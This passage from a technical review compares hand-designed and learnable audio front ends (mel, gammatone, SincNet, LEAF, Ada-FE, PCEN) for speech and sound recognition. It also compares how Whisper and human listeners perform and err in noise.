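On a second measure, which gives more weight to errors on mildly distorted speech, gammatone features match log-mel on the audiobooks and do slightly better on the TED talks. Shah and Raj overstate their results when they write that gammatone features outperform log-mel ones on all datasets. The advantage on ordinary noise is clear only for the small model. Resistance to attack is a better reason to use the difference of gammatones, because the masking-limited attack needed 11.5 dB more noise on the large model as well.

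### What learnable front ends learn

The obvious way to learn a filter bank is to apply a convolutional layer directly to the waveform. With 80 filters of 400 samples each, this means learning 32,000 numbers. Several designs reduce this number by fixing the filters' general shape and learning only a few properties of each filter.

SincNet, which Mirco Ravanelli and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2018 for recognising speakers, learns two numbers per filter. As *DeepGESI* (2025) explains, these are the lowest and highest frequencies the filter lets through, f₁ and f₂:

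g[n] = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n)

Here sinc(x) is sin(x)/x, and n counts samples from the middle of the filter. The first term passes everything below f₂, and the second removes everything below f₁. A bank of 80 such filters has only 160 numbers to learn. SincNet's filters start from mel-spaced frequencies.

LEAF, a front end from Google researchers, makes more of the process trainable. *Audio Spoof Detection with GaborNet* (Maciejko, 2026) describes its parts. The first stage uses Gabor filters, whose response is a tone that swells and fades along a bell curve. Before training, they approximate the mel filter bank. A second stage smooths their output over time, and per-channel energy normalisation (PCEN) then compresses it. Training adjusts all three stages together with the recogniser or classifier that follows them.

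LEAF's filters can move during training, but they hardly do. *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* (Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies from 2023 that found no substantial difference between the filters before and after training. This is weak evidence that the mel scale was right, because the filters would also stay in place if moving them made little difference. Camargo's finding that larger Whisper models tolerate quite different filter shapes makes that explanation plausible.

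LEAF also takes roughly 300 times as much computation as a fixed mel spectrogram, according to Camargo. A later version, EfficientLEAF, needs only 3% of LEAF's computation, which is still about nine times that of the mel spectrogram. Among other changes, it replaces PCEN, which computes a running average frame by frame, with a trainable compression step that processes all frames at once, according to *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025). Its inventors nevertheless concluded that both versions "fail to consistently outperform a fixed mel filterbank".

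### Learned features and overfitting

Vieting and colleagues constrained their front end much less. Its first layer has 150 filters, and its second layer combines their output over time in five different ways, which gives 750 values every 10 milliseconds instead of 80. All the filters start from random numbers, so nothing about the ear is built in. They trained it on 311 hours of telephone conversations, a small amount by current standards.

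With ordinary training, the learned features had a word error rate of 12.4% on the final test, compared with 11.5% for log-mel features. Vieting and colleagues traced most of the difference to overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training recordings that do not carry over to new ones. The simpler of the two remedies they tried was to speed up or slow down the training speech at random by up to 30%, without changing its pitch.

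The other remedy was a new version of SpecAugment, which normally hides blocks of neighbouring channels. Unlike log-mel channels, learned ones have no particular order, and some respond to several separate frequency ranges. The layers before the hidden block can also learn to pass information around it. The new version therefore hides parts of the spectrum first, turns the result back into a waveform and gives that to the front end.

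With both remedies, the error rate of the learned features fell to 11.3%. Log-mel features also improved, to 11.2% with the change of tempo, so the gap shrank from 0.9 percentage points to 0.1. In this experiment, hand-designed features helped about as much as a better training procedure. They also kept the network smaller, since the 750 learned values added about 11 million parameters.

### Front ends that adjust to the sound

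All the front ends described so far apply the same filters to every recording after training. The ear's filtering changes with loudness, because its outer hair cells sharpen the response to faint sounds and amplify them more than loud ones.

Zhang and colleagues imitated this with a front end called Ada-FE. Sound passes through 40 fixed filters, then a second set whose sharpness changes every 11 milliseconds. They define sharpness as the centre frequency divided by the bandwidth, so a 3,000 Hz filter has a bandwidth of 2,000 Hz at a sharpness of 1.5 and 1,200 Hz at 2.5. When a band is faint, its filter becomes narrower and amplifies more. A hand-written rule based on the band's energy sets part of the sharpness, and a small network calculates the rest from the previous frame's output.

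The researchers tested Ada-FE on eight collections of recordings that the system had to sort into categories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of them. Every front end was used with the same classifier.

| Front end | Environmental sounds | Spoken keywords |
|---|---|---|
| LEAF | 51.2 | 89.9 |
| Ada-FE without adjustment | 49.8 | 87.2 |
| Ada-FE | 64.8 | 90.8 |
| Ada-FE without the hand-written rule | 65.3 | 90.9 |

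Adjusting the filters helped, but the hand-written rule from hearing research did not. Zhang and colleagues call the rule "quite essential" in their conclusion, but their results contradict this. The gain on keywords was much smaller than the gain on environmental sounds.

Meng, Sethu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Per-Channel Energy Normalization Front-End for Robust Audio Signal Processing*, kept LEAF's mel-spaced filters at their starting values and adjusted only the normalisation, a simplified PCEN, using a small network to reset two of its parameters in every frame. In one task, identifying which of 1,251 people was speaking, accuracy was 41.3% with a normalisation fixed in advance, 35.5% with one set by training and 49.8% with the adjustable one. When the recordings included background voices, music and sudden changes of loudness, the figures were 40.7%, 34.3% and 49.4%.

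Oddly, the normalisation worked worse after training than at its starting values. The adjustable version was also less accurate than a simpler trained version at identifying the genre of clean music. Neither study tested transcription, which requires different information from the recording than identifying the speaker does.

### Whisper and children's speech

Children's voices are higher and more variable than adults', and recognisers make more mistakes with them. In *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization*, Ahadzi, Pandey and Kinnunen (2026) replaced the log-mel input of Whisper-small, then trained the model further on 136 hours of children talking to a virtual science tutor.

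Their front end keeps 80 mel-spaced filters but applies them directly to the waveform. It follows the envelope in each band, the slow rise and fall of the sound's strength, and smooths away changes faster than about 25 per second. The idea comes from experiments in which listeners recognised speech almost perfectly from the envelopes of only three bands.

| Front end | Word error rate |
|---|---|
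| Log-mel with Whisper's usual scaling | 13.16% |
| Envelopes with the same scaling | 11.99% |
| Envelopes, with each band's average and variation equalised | 11.47% |
| Envelopes with trained PCEN | 11.08% |

The switch to envelopes produced slightly more than half of the total improvement of 2.08 points. A fixed normalisation of each band added 0.52 points, and training the normalisation added another 0.39. Ahadzi and colleagues did not try the better normalisations on log-mel features, so some of the gain might have been possible without envelopes. They also seem to have chosen the best settings by their results on the test recordings, which tends to slightly overstate how well those settings work.

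Gabor filters resemble auditory filters more than the flat-topped ones in the table do, but they did not help here. With trained PCEN, they gave an error rate of 11.71%.

Ahadzi and colleagues also compared their system with Kid-Whisper, an earlier version of Whisper-small trained on the same collection. Kid-Whisper had an error rate of 17.42%, and they attribute the whole difference of 6.34 points to the front end. But their own log-mel system, which uses the same kind of features as Kid-Whisper, had an error rate of 13.16%. About two thirds of the difference must therefore come from something else, presumably how each team trained its model.

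### Filters, normalisation, data and model size

These experiments provide little evidence that the exact spacing of the filters matters much. A log spectrogram with evenly spaced frequencies matched gammatone features, and filters trained from random starting values nearly matched mel filters. Ada-FE, whose filters follow the hertz scale, beat LEAF, whose filters are mel-spaced, but the two front ends also differ in other ways.

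The effect of compression is harder to isolate. Shah and Raj combined gammatone filters with a cube root and mel filters with a logarithm, so their comparison changes both the filters and the compression. Also testing gammatone filters with a logarithm and mel filters with a cube root would have separated the two effects. Their log spectrogram did as well as the gammatone features, so a good result does not require a cube root.

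Normalisation has better support. Ahadzi et al. and Meng et al. each changed it while holding the filters constant, and both found that it mattered. It is also the part of the front end least connected to hearing, since equalising the average and variation of each band is ordinary statistics.

A larger model can make more difference than any of these choices. With log-mel features and no language model, replacing the 13-million-parameter Conformer with the 104-million-parameter Branchformer lowered the error rate on clean audiobooks from 5.25% to 3.66%. That is more than twice the gain from gammatone features in the small model, though the two networks also differ in design.

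Training data may matter most for handling noise. *Whisper-AT* (2023) attributes Whisper's robustness to its 680,000 hours of varied recordings, and found that the model's internal representation keeps enough information about background sounds to identify them. Front ends that use noise subtraction or masking instead remove unwanted sound before it reaches the network. *Whisper-AT* shows that a recogniser can cope with noise while still representing it, as people can when they follow a conversation in a pub and still hear glasses clink. It does not show that removing noise is a mistake.

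None of these studies trained a model of Whisper's size from scratch on more ear-like features. Such features might therefore still help even with so much data, but the results for the larger Branchformer give little reason to expect it.

### People and recognisers in noise

If data can replace imitating the ear, a recogniser with enough data should cope with noise as well as people do. Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, compared native listeners of British English with versions of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. They mixed spoken sentences with either steady noise that had the spectrum of speech or noise from a pub. In some recordings, the talkers wore cotton face masks.

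*Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, an account from Chodroff's university, UZH, reports that Whisper large-v3 did significantly better than the human listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it matched them. The words were hard to predict from the ones before them, so Whisper could not have relied mainly on context.

According to UZH, Whisper large-v3 was trained on about 4.4 million hours of speech, or more than 500 years. A child who heard speech during every waking hour for five years would hear fewer than 30,000 hours. If knowledge of human hearing has a practical use here, it may be to reduce the amount of speech needed for training, which would matter most for languages with few recordings.

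Results from other tests are less favourable to machines. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* rates modern recognisers from normal to mildly impaired by human standards. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested speech that had passed through digital radio and telephone coding, with bursts of transmission errors. People did significantly better than Google's recogniser in every condition. They also did better than the large version of Whisper, except with one type of coding and the shortest bursts, where the difference was not significant. Transmission errors distort speech differently from background noise, and Whisper's training data may have contained fewer examples of them.

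### Do robust recognisers make human errors?

*Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024) tested four recognisers on noisy speech from second-language speakers. Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners, but its errors differed substantially from theirs, especially in strong noise.

UZH describes the same contrast for native speech. Listeners who missed part of a sentence tended to write a fragment, and what they wrote was nearly always grammatical. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish. Whisper usually wrote a complete, grammatical sentence but filled the gaps with completely wrong words.

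Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, counted the errors of each type that people and speech recognition systems made on Arabic sentences mixed with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. The 20 sighted listeners with normal hearing most often omitted words and least often inserted them. Omissions were the least common error for Whisper and TurboScribe, a commercial service.

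The pattern agrees with the English results, but the exact figures should be treated with caution. For most groups, the published error rate for all sentences equals the sum of the rates for commands and for questions, although it should lie between them. Between the mildest and the strongest noise, the error rate rose by 35 points for the sighted listeners and by 39 for Whisper, and the overall difference between people and machines was not significant. Aldholmi nevertheless describes the machines as declining much more sharply than people in strong noise.

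The contrast may come partly from the task. A person who is unsure of a word can leave it out, and may prefer that to guessing wrong. Whisper learned to produce complete transcripts, so it tends to write something plausible. The difference still matters to readers, because a fluent wrong sentence is harder to notice than a gap.
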